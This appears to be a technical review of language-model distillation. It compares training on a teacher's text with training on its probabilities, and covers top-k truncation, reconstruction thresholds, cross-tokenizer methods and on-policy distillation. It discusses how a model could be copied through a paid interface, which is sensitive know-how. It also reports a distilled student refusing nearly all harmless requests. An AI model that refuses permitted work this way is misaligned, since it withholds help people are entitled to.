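Matched comparisons on long reasoning are rare because most distillation in that area uses text alone. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons: proprietary teachers often don't provide logits, and different model families split text into different tokens. Neither problem arises when the teacher and student are copies of the same model. The teacher can still have an advantage over the student if its prompt contains information that the student never sees.

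*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six text-adventure games. The teacher's prompt included a record of its earlier attempts at each game. Both students started from the same weights as the teacher but did not have the record. At recorded points in the games, the teacher wrote its reasoning and its next command. One student learned from those tokens, and the other learned from the teacher's full distribution at every position.

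Without training, the model averaged a normalised game score of 18.5, or 45.6 with the record in its prompt. The student trained on tokens reached 43.1 and the student trained on full distributions 43.4, each averaged over 16 runs. Text alone recovered about 91 percent of the benefit of having the record, and the full distributions added roughly one percentage point. The soft-target student's lead comes from a single game, *Detective*, where it scored 92.8 against 84.3. The text-only student was ahead in the other five games by 0.1 to 3.8 points.

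Two features of this experiment make the result informative. The students went over the data 16 times, which should have favoured soft targets if memorising single sampled tokens were a serious problem. Each student was also the same size as its teacher, so capacity didn't limit it as it may have limited Wang and colleagues' small students. However, a student that starts out so similar to its teacher has less to learn from each token, and six games is a small sample.

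*Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for training on probabilities in mathematics problems. The extra information here is a strategy for solving the problem. Both versions train the student on the same successful answers, which were written with a strategy's help. One version minimises the forward KL on those answers, and the other fine-tunes on their text.

| Test | Text only | Soft targets | Difference |
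|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.8 | 82.7 | +2.9 |
| AMC23 | 53.0 | 55.9 | +2.9 |
| Olympiad | 47.0 | 50.0 | +3.0 |
| AIME24 | 17.3 | 19.7 | +2.4 |
| Average | 49.3 | 52.1 | +2.8 |

The consistent results across the four tests are somewhat reassuring, although the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds. Its explanation also follows from the gradients. Most tokens in a worked solution are routine, and the strategy hardly changes their probabilities. Soft targets therefore barely change the student's predictions for those tokens and concentrate the training on the steps the strategy affects, whereas fine-tuning on text still pushes the student toward every token in the text.

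This could apply to other experiments where the student is already close to its teacher, but Gou and colleagues used a similar setup and found almost no effect. One difference is that *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* makes its comparison within a reinforcement learning method. Each update changes the model that attempts the next problem, so a small early advantage could grow as training continues.

The variance formula predicts small differences when a teacher is confident. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked at every next-token probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model produced over 16 prompts and answers, and found that only 0.0023 percent were above 0.01. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so that is roughly one token per position. Most positions must therefore have had one obvious continuation.

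### The loss matters too

The method used to train on a teacher's probabilities can change the result more than the choice between probabilities and text. Kim and colleagues distilled the same GPT-2 model into students with about 0.1 billion parameters, using the Dolly instruction-following dataset and giving every student soft targets. They scored the students with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the student's answer, and averaged the scores over five test sets and five seeds. Their own loss, which matches the differences between logits, scored highest.

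| Loss, all with soft targets | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 16.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon variant from Agarwal and colleagues | 18.87 |
| Reverse KL, as in *MiniLLM* | 18.88 |
| Concrete Score Distillation | 20.65 |
| The teacher itself | 22.99 |

Forward KL ranked last of the ten losses tested. Most of the matched comparisons use it as their only soft-target method, so they may understate how much soft targets help. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it appears, though, because ROUGE-L scores an answer by its similarity to the reference, whether or not the answer is correct.

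The ranking of the losses changed when Kim and colleagues switched to a test with right and wrong answers. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 2-billion-parameter one on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with both models already instruction-tuned. The student trained with forward KL solved 24.0 percent of the test problems, close to the best result of 25.8 percent. Students trained with reverse KL and several other losses solved none, and often wrote very long workings without reaching an answer. With so little data, the harm from a poorly chosen loss can far outweigh the benefit of seeing the teacher's probabilities.

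Wang and colleagues tested eight losses that use the teacher's probabilities alongside a text-only student. For Qwen2.5 7B → 3B, the eight losses scored between 51.4 and 53.2, and the text-only student scored 52.5, above four of them and below the other four. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, the losses associated with *MiniLLM* and with Agarwal and colleagues, were both less than half a point ahead of text. In mathematics, reverse KL was 4.7 points behind text, while the best of the rival soft losses was 2.4 points ahead. For the Llama pair, all eight losses beat text by more than 4 points, so the advantage there doesn't depend on which of them is used.

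#### Mixing text and probabilities

Someone with access to the probabilities has the text as well and can train on both. Wang and colleagues' main proposal is to do so, with the loss

λ × (soft-target loss) + (1 − λ) × (sampled-token loss)

where λ is the weight on the probabilities. With a fixed λ, the mixture scored 53.6 for Qwen2.5 7B → 3B, which beats both text and soft targets alone. For the Llama pair it scored 24.2, one point more than soft targets. More elaborate versions raised these to 55.2 and 26.3. In the mathematics pair and both coding pairs, too, a mixture averaged higher than either target alone.

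This is hard to reconcile with the variance argument. Both losses have the same average gradient when the text is a fair sample, so a mixture should be a less noisy version of text-only training. For the Llama pair, Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which gives the sampled tokens a weight of 0.05 and cuts the variance they contribute to 1/400. In theory, the result should be almost indistinguishable from pure soft targets. That may be true for the Llama pair, since a one-point difference is within the spread on most of the tests, but the gain for Qwen2.5 is harder to attribute to noise.

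Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "bridges" from "gardens". A bridge is a point where one wrong token can ruin everything after it, such as an operator in a calculation. A garden is a point where several tokens are acceptable, such as the choice between "excellent" and "great". They found that students trained on sampled tokens make sharper predictions, which helps at bridges, while students trained on soft targets spread probability more widely, which helps in gardens. The student trained on a mixture of the two matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but stayed closer to the teacher when continuing its own text.

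The explanation is plausible, but the theorem behind it assumes part of what it needs to show, namely that the soft-target student is underconfident at bridges. One of the paper's control experiments also suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the gain may come from sharper predictions overall. Adding an entropy regulariser, which acts on the spread of the student's predictions in the same way at every position, raised the soft-target score for Qwen2.5 7B → 3B from 51.9 to 54.5, most of the way to the best mixture's score, with no sampled tokens in the loss. Training on text decoded at a low temperature would also sharpen the student's predictions.

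Combining forward KL with a loss on the tokens in the teacher's text does not always help. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, tried several weightings of the two losses and found all of them worse than forward KL alone. This may be because their teacher generated text greedily, always choosing the most likely token, which makes those tokens biased targets.

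The scores for mixtures slightly overstate the value of access to the teacher's probabilities. Wang and colleagues report different values of λ for different models, from 0.95 for Llama down to 0.1 for DeepSeek-Coder, and the text-only students had no comparable setting to adjust. The most successful mixture also contains an extra term computed from the student's own logits and the sampled token. A text-only student could use both this term and the entropy regulariser, since neither requires the teacher's probabilities. With these additions it might match some of the mixtures, but the published comparisons don't include such a student.

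### How much extra text would close the gap

A data multiplier is a natural way to express the value of soft targets. If a student trained on 10,000 answers with the teacher's probabilities reaches the same score as a text-only student trained on 30,000 answers, the multiplier is 3. Measuring it requires training text-only students on increasing amounts of text while holding the teacher, student and training method fixed. None of the experiments described here did this. Wang and colleagues report one amount of data for each pair of models, so their results show the gap in points but not how quickly more text would close it.

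Ghita and colleagues come nearest to measuring how many times more text a student needs to match one trained on soft targets. They had Qwen3-32B sort up to 400,000 financial news headlines into 35 classes, with its reasoning written out, and trained students half its size on increasing amounts of this data, with three seeds each. They scored the students against the teacher's own labels using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. When the training data included the reasoning, the soft-target student had the highest macro F1 at every data size and kept improving, while the text-only students improved quickly and then levelled off. No amount of text in the experiment was enough for them to match the soft-target student, so the results give no finite multiplier.

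The plateau probably has more to do with LoRA, which the text-only students used while the soft-target students updated all the weights in their transformer blocks. Ghita and colleagues suggest that LoRA's small added matrices became the limit. They also ran both methods on the full-size teacher, which agreed perfectly with its own labels before training. After 200,000 examples, the version trained on logits scored 0.85 and the LoRA version 0.71. Capacity can't explain that drop, because the student and the teacher were the same network.

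A different metric would also change the multiplier. Text-only students trained on the labels alone had the lowest log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence. On MMLU, text-only students trained with the reasoning overtook the soft-target students at the largest data sizes. By either measure, adding soft targets would do harm at those sizes. Macro F1 against the teacher's labels measures how closely a student matches the teacher, which is where soft targets should do best.

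Calculating a multiplier also requires text that improves the student on its own. Swift and Psounis trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 million tokens of educational web pages, with and without the probabilities of a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher. Over nine benchmarks, the student averaged 0.4236 before training, 0.4227 after training on the text and 0.4232 after training with the probabilities added. Both versions scored slightly below the starting model, and people had written most of the text, so the near-tie is weak evidence about copying a teacher. Their full method reached 0.4358, but it also trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations.

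Gou and colleagues measured how a student improves with more text alone, which is half of what is needed to estimate how much extra text soft targets are worth. On 749 software engineering tasks, they increased the teacher-written text sixteenfold, from about 10 million to 172 million tokens. The share of the teacher's advantage that the student kept rose from 31.8 to 64.8 percent. The share of tasks solved rose from about 28 to 51 percent, or nearly 6 percentage points for each doubling of the text. At that rate, the 2.8-point lead in *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* would be worth about 1.4 times as much text, and the 6.8-point lead of the Llama student a little over twice as much. These estimates are rough because they apply the rate from one student and task to others, and a student near the limit of what it can learn would improve less with each doubling.

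For a developer who runs both models, computing time may be a more useful measure than the amount of text. Wang and colleagues timed the training of a Qwen2.5 3B student with a 7B teacher on four A100 GPUs. A step took 8.3 seconds with text alone and 14.1 seconds with soft targets. Soft targets take longer because the teacher has to process every training example again to produce its probabilities. Once the teacher has written its answers, a text-only student can therefore take about 1.7 steps in the time a soft-target student takes one.

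## What a few visible probabilities are worth

Most of the soft-target students above learned from the teacher's full distribution at every position. Paid interfaces return much less. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a well-known service that returned either sampled text or the five highest log-probabilities. Developers who own both models often truncate the distributions too, because storing them in full takes so much space. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the full distributions for one large collection of web text would take up about 260 petabytes.

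A student trained on five teacher probabilities per position can get nearly half the benefit of the full distribution, or do worse than a student with no teacher, depending on how the loss treats the tokens whose probabilities are missing.

### Why the top k make a biased target

With two visible tokens in the "mat" example, the rescaled targets are 0.73 for "mat", 0.27 for "sofa" and zero for everything else. A student that learns these targets becomes overconfident about "mat" and never writes "roof".

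Anshumann and colleagues prove that skipping the rescaling doesn't help. If M is the total visible probability, the gradient for a visible token's logit is

M · Q(v) − P(v)

and for an unseen token it is M · Q(v). These reach zero only when the student gives each visible token P(v)/M and each unseen token nothing, which is the rescaled distribution again.

In their pretraining experiments with a 300-million-parameter student, the bias made training on five visible tokens worse than using no teacher. The student's loss was 2.96 with five visible tokens, 2.81 with no teacher, and about 2.75 with the full distribution. One fix, giving the leftover probability to the token that comes next in the training text, recovered a large part of the benefit.

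| Visible tokens | Loss, top k alone | Loss with the fix | Share of the full benefit with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 2.81 | −5% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 44% |
| 10 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 61% |
| 20 | 2.83 | 2.76 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 83% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 97% |

Seeing a single probability did not help here, although Zhao and Zhu's rates suggest that even one per written token can help with a suitable loss. The baseline student had no teacher, so the percentages also include knowledge that the teacher's text would have supplied.

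Another fix treats all the unseen tokens as one "ghost token" whose probability is the tail mass. Anyone who sees true log-probabilities can calculate the tail mass by subtracting the visible probabilities from one. With 50 visible tokens, this fix lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and left the student well calibrated, so its predicted probabilities matched how often it was right. The student still learned nothing about how the teacher divides the tail among tokens.

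Someone who buys the teacher's text together with its top k log-probabilities can do better in principle, because the text itself contains samples from the tail. If y is the token the teacher wrote, the loss

−Σ_{v visible} P(v) log Q(v) − 1[y unseen] log Q(y)

uses the probabilities for the visible tokens and counts the written token only when it falls outside them. The teacher writes each unseen token v with probability P(v), so at temperature 1 this loss averages out to the full soft-target loss, with no bias. For the "mat" example and its half-trained student, two visible probabilities reduce the variance of the gradient from 0.52 to about 0.11. A few probabilities can therefore remove most of the noise in sampled text.

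Busbridge and colleagues found that training on the actual next token alongside the teacher's truncated probabilities removes much of the loss that truncation adds. They pretrained students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and measured their loss on real text. Keeping only the teacher's top 128 tokens raised the loss by 0.11 nats (natural-log units), and keeping the smallest set of tokens that held 90 percent of the probability raised it by 0.13. Weighting the truncated targets 0.7 and the actual next token 0.3 brought the loss at k = 128 within 0.01 of the result with full distributions. Without that mixture, the penalty was several times what Anshumann and colleagues saw at k = 100, so it evidently varies with the models and the data.

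### Sampling tokens instead of taking the top k

A top-k target is biased because it always leaves out tokens that rank below the top k. A developer who runs the teacher can avoid this bias by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, as Anshumann and colleagues did, and using their frequencies as the target. A token with a probability of 1 percent is usually missing from this target and gets too much weight when it does appear, but its average weight is correct.

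They checked this by comparing gradients on one batch. With about 12 distinct sampled tokens per position, the gradient was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient. With the top 12 tokens it was 58 degrees off, and with the top 300 it was still 30 degrees off.

Their largest experiment distilled Llama 3 8B into a student with 3 billion parameters over 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Target for the 3B student | Loss | Benchmark average | Average after instruction tuning |
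|---|---|---|---|
| Web text alone | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The top-12 student predicted text worse than the student trained without a teacher but scored higher on the benchmarks, so the loss exaggerates how much truncation harms a student's abilities. But when a larger model graded the students' written answers, the top-12 student scored 58.0, the student without a teacher scored 60.2, and the student with 12 sampled tokens scored 65.6.

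Customers usually can't copy this method, because the operator decides which tokens to show and shows the most probable ones. To get 12 draws at every position, a customer would have to send the same text 12 times for each position.

### Rescaling the student as well

Another loss rescales both models' probabilities over the teacher's top k tokens and compares only those. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that this loss does not control how much probability the student puts outside the top k.

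This is because rescaled probabilities depend only on the differences between the visible logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the loss unchanged but moves probability between the visible tokens and the tail. In their example, the vocabulary has twelve tokens, and the top four hold 80 percent of the teacher's probability, in the proportions 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. One student matches the teacher exactly. The other has the same logits, except that the four visible ones are lower by ln 6, which triples its tail mass from 0.20 to 0.60. After rescaling, both students match the teacher's top four exactly and have zero loss, but the second student's full forward KL is 0.335.

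Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, split the full divergence in a way that makes the gap easy to locate. With M as the teacher's visible probability, the forward KL equals

M · KL(visible) + (1 − M) · KL(unseen) + KL(split)

where KL(visible) and KL(unseen) compare the two models' rescaled probabilities within each group, and KL(split) compares how they divide probability between the groups. The rescaled loss contains only KL(visible). In the twelve-token example the whole 0.335 comes from KL(split).

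Khanbayov and Kurban derive a matching result for the gradient. A language model computes a list of numbers at each position, its hidden state, and the output layer holds a vector for every token. A token's logit is the product of its vector and the hidden state. Let m_P and m_Q be the teacher's and the student's tail mass. Let Δ_P be the average of the student's output vectors for the visible tokens minus the average for the unseen ones, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and Δ_Q the same difference weighted by the student's. Then the gradient with respect to the student's hidden state is

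full gradient = truncated gradient + m_P Δ_P − m_Q Δ_Q

The equation is exact at each position, so it is also exact when summed over a dataset. Training on the truncated loss uses only the first term. The student's tail mass can still drift, because the updates alter weights that affect every token, and the loss does not correct this drift.

Training a Llama 3.2 1B student on only the top 256 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, with no ordinary next-token loss, increased the probability the student gave to the tail, meaning all the other tokens. The teacher's tail mass averaged 0.022. The student's started at 0.050 and rose to 0.078 after 500 steps, while that of a student trained on full distributions fell slightly to 0.047. Much of the extra probability went to common word fragments such as "re" and "un". This is the opposite of the error that Anshumann and colleagues describe, where the student learns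 to give the tail nothing. Adding the ordinary loss reduced the difference between the two students to about a quarter of its size, with tail masses of 0.054 for the top-256 student and 0.047 for the full-distribution student.

### How much the drift costs

In Khanbayov and Kurban's off-policy runs, using only the teacher's probabilities for its top 256 tokens raised the student's loss modestly. With the same Llama pair, the student's perplexity on new text (the exponential of its average loss) was 12.15 with the top 256 tokens and 11.65 with full distributions, a difference of about 0.04 nats in loss.

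The size of the student mattered more than the number of visible probabilities. With Qwen3 8B as the teacher and the top 64 tokens as targets, a 0.6B student ended with a divergence from the teacher of 0.825 and a 1.7B student with 0.430, a factor of 1.92. Raising the number of target tokens from 64 to 1,024 for the 0.6B student lowered its divergence only to 0.731, a factor of 1.13.

They also compared the top 1,024 tokens with the full distribution on five pairs of models. The full distribution did clearly better with a Gemma 3 teacher (a perplexity of 14.3 against 15.4), very slightly better with Llama and SmolLM2, and slightly worse with both Qwen3 teachers. The Qwen3 teachers put the least probability outside their top 1,024 tokens and the Gemma teacher put the most. This may explain why truncation hurt so much more with Gemma, but not why the extra information would make a Qwen3 student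 worse.

These runs were very short, at most about a million tokens for the perplexity comparisons, and Khanbayov and Kurban did not test the students on any capability benchmarks. They also found that keeping only the top tokens did far more harm when the student wrote the training text itself. At positions where the teacher was uncertain, the divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full distribution. That student had no ordinary next-token loss to limit the probability it gave to tokens outside the top 100.

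### The d + 1 threshold

The probabilities an interface shows constrain the ones it leaves out. A teacher's hidden state has d numbers, typically a few thousand, and these determine its logits for the entire vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. If someone knows the output layer, each visible logit gives one linear equation in those d numbers. Converting logits to probabilities preserves only the differences between them, which removes one equation, so it takes d + 1 visible log-probabilities to determine the hidden state and therefore every other probability.

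When the visible probabilities give fewer equations than the model has hidden dimensions, many different distributions fit them equally well. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, and five visible tokens give only four equations.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured the threshold on seven open-weight teachers with hidden dimensions d from 2,048 to 8,192. They credit the threshold to earlier work on extracting output layers through interfaces. On all seven teachers, d + 1 log-probabilities were enough to recover the full distribution. The error can become tiny before the threshold, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B at nine-tenths of it. But with 256 visible tokens from Qwen3 1.7B, the reconstruction did not closely match the true distribution, with a divergence of 0.485. The published distillation studies they list used between 10 and 128 tokens, which is 14 to 500 times below the threshold.

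The threshold rules out an exact reconstruction of the teacher's state at one position from a handful of log-probabilities. Someone copying a model through an interface would also need the teacher's output layer to use this method. The threshold matters less for training a student, which learns from millions of positions and doesn't need the complete distribution at any one of them.

### Why studies of truncation disagree

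Ghita and Desai provide the best evidence that truncation is harmless. They distilled Qwen3 4B into Qwen3 1.7B on about 536,000 examples with reasoning traces, varying how many of the teacher's probabilities they kept for each token, from all 151,936 in the vocabulary down to the top 15. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions, the student trained on the top 15 scored 47.7 percent and the student trained on the full distribution scored 47.4 percent, averaged over three seeds. The top-15 student matched the teacher's full distribution less closely, but this didn't lower its score. A larger Qwen3 pair gave the same result.

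There are two reasons for caution. All the distilled students in the main experiment scored below the original Qwen3 1.7B, so truncation did no extra harm, but the experiment can't show whether it preserves a benefit. Ghita and Desai also had to add the markers that open and close a reasoning trace to the visible set by hand, because students trained without them often never finished reasoning. When they tried NVIDIA's Nemotron models without adding the markers, the top 131 tokens worked as well as the full vocabulary. With the top 13 or 26, the student failed to produce the closing marker and could not be scored.

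*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilling Llama 3.1 8B into a 3.2-billion-parameter student with probabilities for only the top 100 tokens gave nearly the same training loss as using full distributions. The profiling runs lasted only 15 iterations, too few to show much about the finished student.

On the other side, Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, show that the tail contains something useful. Their tail-aware divergence splits the forward KL into a part for the top K tokens, with the tail mass counted as one extra token, and a part for the proportions within the tail. It then multiplies the tail part by

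β / (average tail mass in the sequence)

so that it no longer nearly vanishes when the teacher is confident. They pretrained five small students on 2 to 2.8 billion tokens of general text. With K = 10 and β = 2, average benchmark scores were 1.2 to 2.2 points higher than with the ordinary forward KL. Both methods use the full distribution, so the experiment doesn't measure the cost of truncation directly. It does suggest that the proportions within the tail, which a top-ten interface never shows, can be worth a point or two in pretraining.

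Khanbayov and Kurban also cite Shen, Chen and Mao's 2026 study of tool use. In that study, the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of the probability, but they included the token that mattered for the decision on only 0.4 percent of the prompts examined. The teacher would almost never write a token outside the top 32, so the missing information was presumably about how firmly to avoid that token.

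Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of text used. On web text, the teachers that Khanbayov and Kurban measured left an average of 3 to 15 percent of their probability outside the top 64 tokens. On Ghita and Desai's reasoning traces, the top 15 tokens held at least 99 percent of the probability at 93 percent of positions. The studies that found truncation clearly hurt mostly trained on general text and measured the loss or calibration, while Ghita and Desai trained on reasoning traces and measured correct answers. Copying a model's abilities is closer to Ghita and Desai's setting, where truncation removes little. But soft targets also add less to sampled text when the teacher is that confident, so the visible probabilities may not help much even if truncation does little harm.

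### When the two models use different tokens

All of these methods assume that the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, but models from different developers often don't. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vocabulary of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, contains only about 30 percent of Mistral's. If the teacher has a single token for "sofa" and the student writes it as "so" and "fa", the teacher's probability of 0.237 has no matching entry in the student's distribution. The positions also stop lining up, because the student needs two steps where the teacher takes one.

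Boizard and colleagues' Universal Logit Distillation gets around this by ignoring which token each probability belongs to. It sorts both models' probabilities from largest to smallest, adds up the absolute differences between them, and combines the result with the ordinary loss on the teacher's text:

−log Q(y) + 1.5 × Σ_i |P_(i) − Q_(i)|

Here P_(i) is the teacher's i-th largest probability and Q_(i) is the student's. For the distributions in the "mat" example, the sum is 0.49. It would still be 0.49 if the student gave its 0.40 to "moon" and its 0.10 to "mat". The student therefore learns how confident to be from the added term, but learns which words to use only from the text. The method also pairs positions by number, so after the two models split a word differently, it compares predictions from different places in the text.

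Even so, training with the extra term beat training on text alone. Boizard and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B answer questions and summarise dialogues, then trained three students of 350 to 560 million parameters on the outputs, with and without the term. Averaged over the six teacher-student pairs, the term added 2.3 and 2.4 points on two tests of finding answers in a passage, and 0.7 to 1.4 points on two other question-answering tests and a summarising test. They also varied the amount of data for one pair, and report that the student trained with the term did better with half the data than the text-only student with all of it, which would be a data multiplier of at least two.

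This multiplier is unlikely to reflect knowledge in the teacher's probabilities, because the extra term carries no information about particular words. The term probably works mainly by keeping the student from becoming overconfident, and Boizard and colleagues did find that it reduced overfitting. Label smoothing or stopping training earlier might give a text-only student some of the same benefit, but the text-only baseline included neither.

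The tokenizer mismatch further reduces the value of visible log-probabilities to someone copying another developer's model. The usual soft-target losses need a student that shares the teacher's tokenizer, which may rule out the best open-weight model to start from. For a student with a different tokenizer, a list of the top five tokens mostly shows how confident the teacher was. The teacher's text needs no conversion for such a student, and the log-probabilities of the tokens it wrote are easier to carry over than the top-five list, because their sum across a word is roughly the teacher's log-probability for that word, however the student would split it.

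## When the teacher scores the student's own text

A student trained on its teacher's text learns only from contexts that appear in that text. If the student makes a mistake its teacher never makes, it has to continue from a context its training data didn't cover, which can lead to more mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on text it generated itself. This is the strongest case for using the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher has to score tokens that the student generated.

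### One round of training

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a simple version, with code. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the training program records the log-probability it gave each token. The teacher then reads the answers and returns its own log-probability for the same tokens. Each token y gets the score

log P(y) − log Q(y)

where P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, which on average reduces the reverse KL. The teacher writes nothing, so scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, and it works on unfinished answers too.

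Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 + 4 × 5?" and the student writes "First add 3 and 4 to get 7, then multiply by 5 to get 35." With made-up probabilities, four of its tokens might score like this:

| Token | add | 7 | then | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Score | −3.40 | +0.01 | −0.41 | +0.02 |

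The token "add", where the answer went wrong, gets the large penalty. The wrong result, "35", gets no penalty because it follows from the words before it. Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student answered it as if it were plain arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its heaviest penalties to tokens that opened misleading phrases and didn't penalise the final answer.

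Training on the teacher's own answers would also make the student less likely to write "add", since those answers would start with the multiplication. But they wouldn't show the student what to do after the mistake. Suppose that after "to get 7," the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.02. About once in 50 attempts the student writes "wait", scores +2.71, and becomes more likely to catch the error next time.

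All this requires an interface that can score text the student wrote. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for the teacher's own text will rarely include one for "add", because the teacher hardly ever writes it there. If the interface lets users supply the start of an answer, they can have the teacher continue the student's unfinished attempt. The continuation may show how to recover, but each request covers only one position in the student's text.

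### MiniLLM and GKD

*MiniLLM* and Agarwal and colleagues' paper on GKD brought this approach to language models in 2023. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) explain how the two methods differ in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* *MiniLLM* minimises the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers, so the signal for each token also depends on the scores of later tokens. GKD compares the models' next-token distributions separately at each position in the student's text, and can use forward KL, reverse KL or a blend.

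Strauss and colleagues say the methods in both papers did better than off-policy distillation. *DistillLens* (2026) also found that on-policy methods scored higher than off-policy ones on five instruction-following tests, but says they usually train more slowly. These results don't show how much the probabilities contributed, because the student's training text also changed.

Counting later scores has a side effect. Strauss and colleagues prove that *MiniLLM*'s kind of objective acts as though the teacher's probability for each token v were proportional to

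P(v) × exp(−D(v))

where D(v) is the reverse KL between the two models' continuations after v. The student therefore drifts toward tokens after which the models agree, even if the teacher would rarely write them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models agree on them easily. When a Qwen3 8B teacher trained a 1.7B student this way on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the student ended up refusing nearly all the harmless ones, although the teacher refused only 17.5 percent of them. Position-by-position training had no such problem. Thinking Machines Lab also uses only each token's own score, and found no benefit from adding the later ones.

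### Qwen3 and reinforcement learning

The best-known result comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight models. The team improved an 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on teacher-written text, in two ways. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
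|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on both tests with a tenth of the computing time. That time doesn't include training the teacher, and the lead on AIME is only about two problems.

Without scores from a teacher, reinforcement learning still added 12.6 points on AIME, compared with 19.4 for on-policy distillation. A developer without scoring access could therefore get about two-thirds of the distillation gain by using ten times as much computing time. But the table has no row for further training on the teacher's text, which someone copying a model through a text-only interface would naturally try next.

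### How much teacher text the scores can replace

Thinking Machines Lab estimated that missing row while replicating the Qwen result. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another model, QwQ-32B, which brought the student to 60 percent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the text-only phase, the lab estimated that training on text alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation on 77,000 prompts improved the student as much as 1.6 million more written answers would have, or about 20 times as many.

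| Going from 60 to 70 percent | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher text (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about one-ninth as much compute as training on the teacher's text if that text already exists, and about one-thirtieth as much if the developer has to generate it.

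I would treat these ratios as rough.

The figure of 2 million prompts extrapolates the trend to five times the data the lab tried. The teacher also changed from QwQ-32B, which generated the text, to Qwen3-8B, which supplied the scores. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's own base model, and the lab found it a slightly better teacher than Qwen3-32B. Some of the improvement may come from this better-matched teacher.

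In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as a teacher to score answers from a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Even training on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 scored attempts, brought the copy close to its teacher. The lab interprets this to mean that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for good strategies, which distillation can skip. That should worry a company that has paid for the search, although an outsider usually can't start from the teacher's base model.

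In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the alternative, fine-tuning students on the teacher's text. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher for two smaller students. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter student to combine the skills of two teachers, both made by applying reinforcement learning to that student. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions or three programming tests.

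| Student and teacher | Before | Teacher's text | On-policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, larger teacher, mathematics | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 59.7 |
| 4B, larger teacher, mathematics | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 59.7 |
| 4B, teacher made from the student, mathematics | 15.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| 4B, teacher made from the student, programming | 52.4 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 61.2 |

With the larger teacher, on-policy distillation beat training on the teacher's text alone by 9.6 points in mathematics and 7.5 in programming. With teachers made from the student, its lead fell to 2.1 points in mathematics and to zero in programming, and training on text alone closed about 95 percent of the gap to the teacher. A student that resembles its teacher probably writes similar text, so the teacher's answers already cover most of what the student will generate.

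Log-probabilities also allow a student to outperform its teacher. Yang and colleagues took the difference between the teacher's log-probabilities and those of a reference model, such as the student before training, and multiplied it by 1.25. The student of a single mathematics teacher then averaged 48.0, compared with the teacher's 46.0. A factor of 1.5 sometimes made training unstable.

### Probabilities or student-written text

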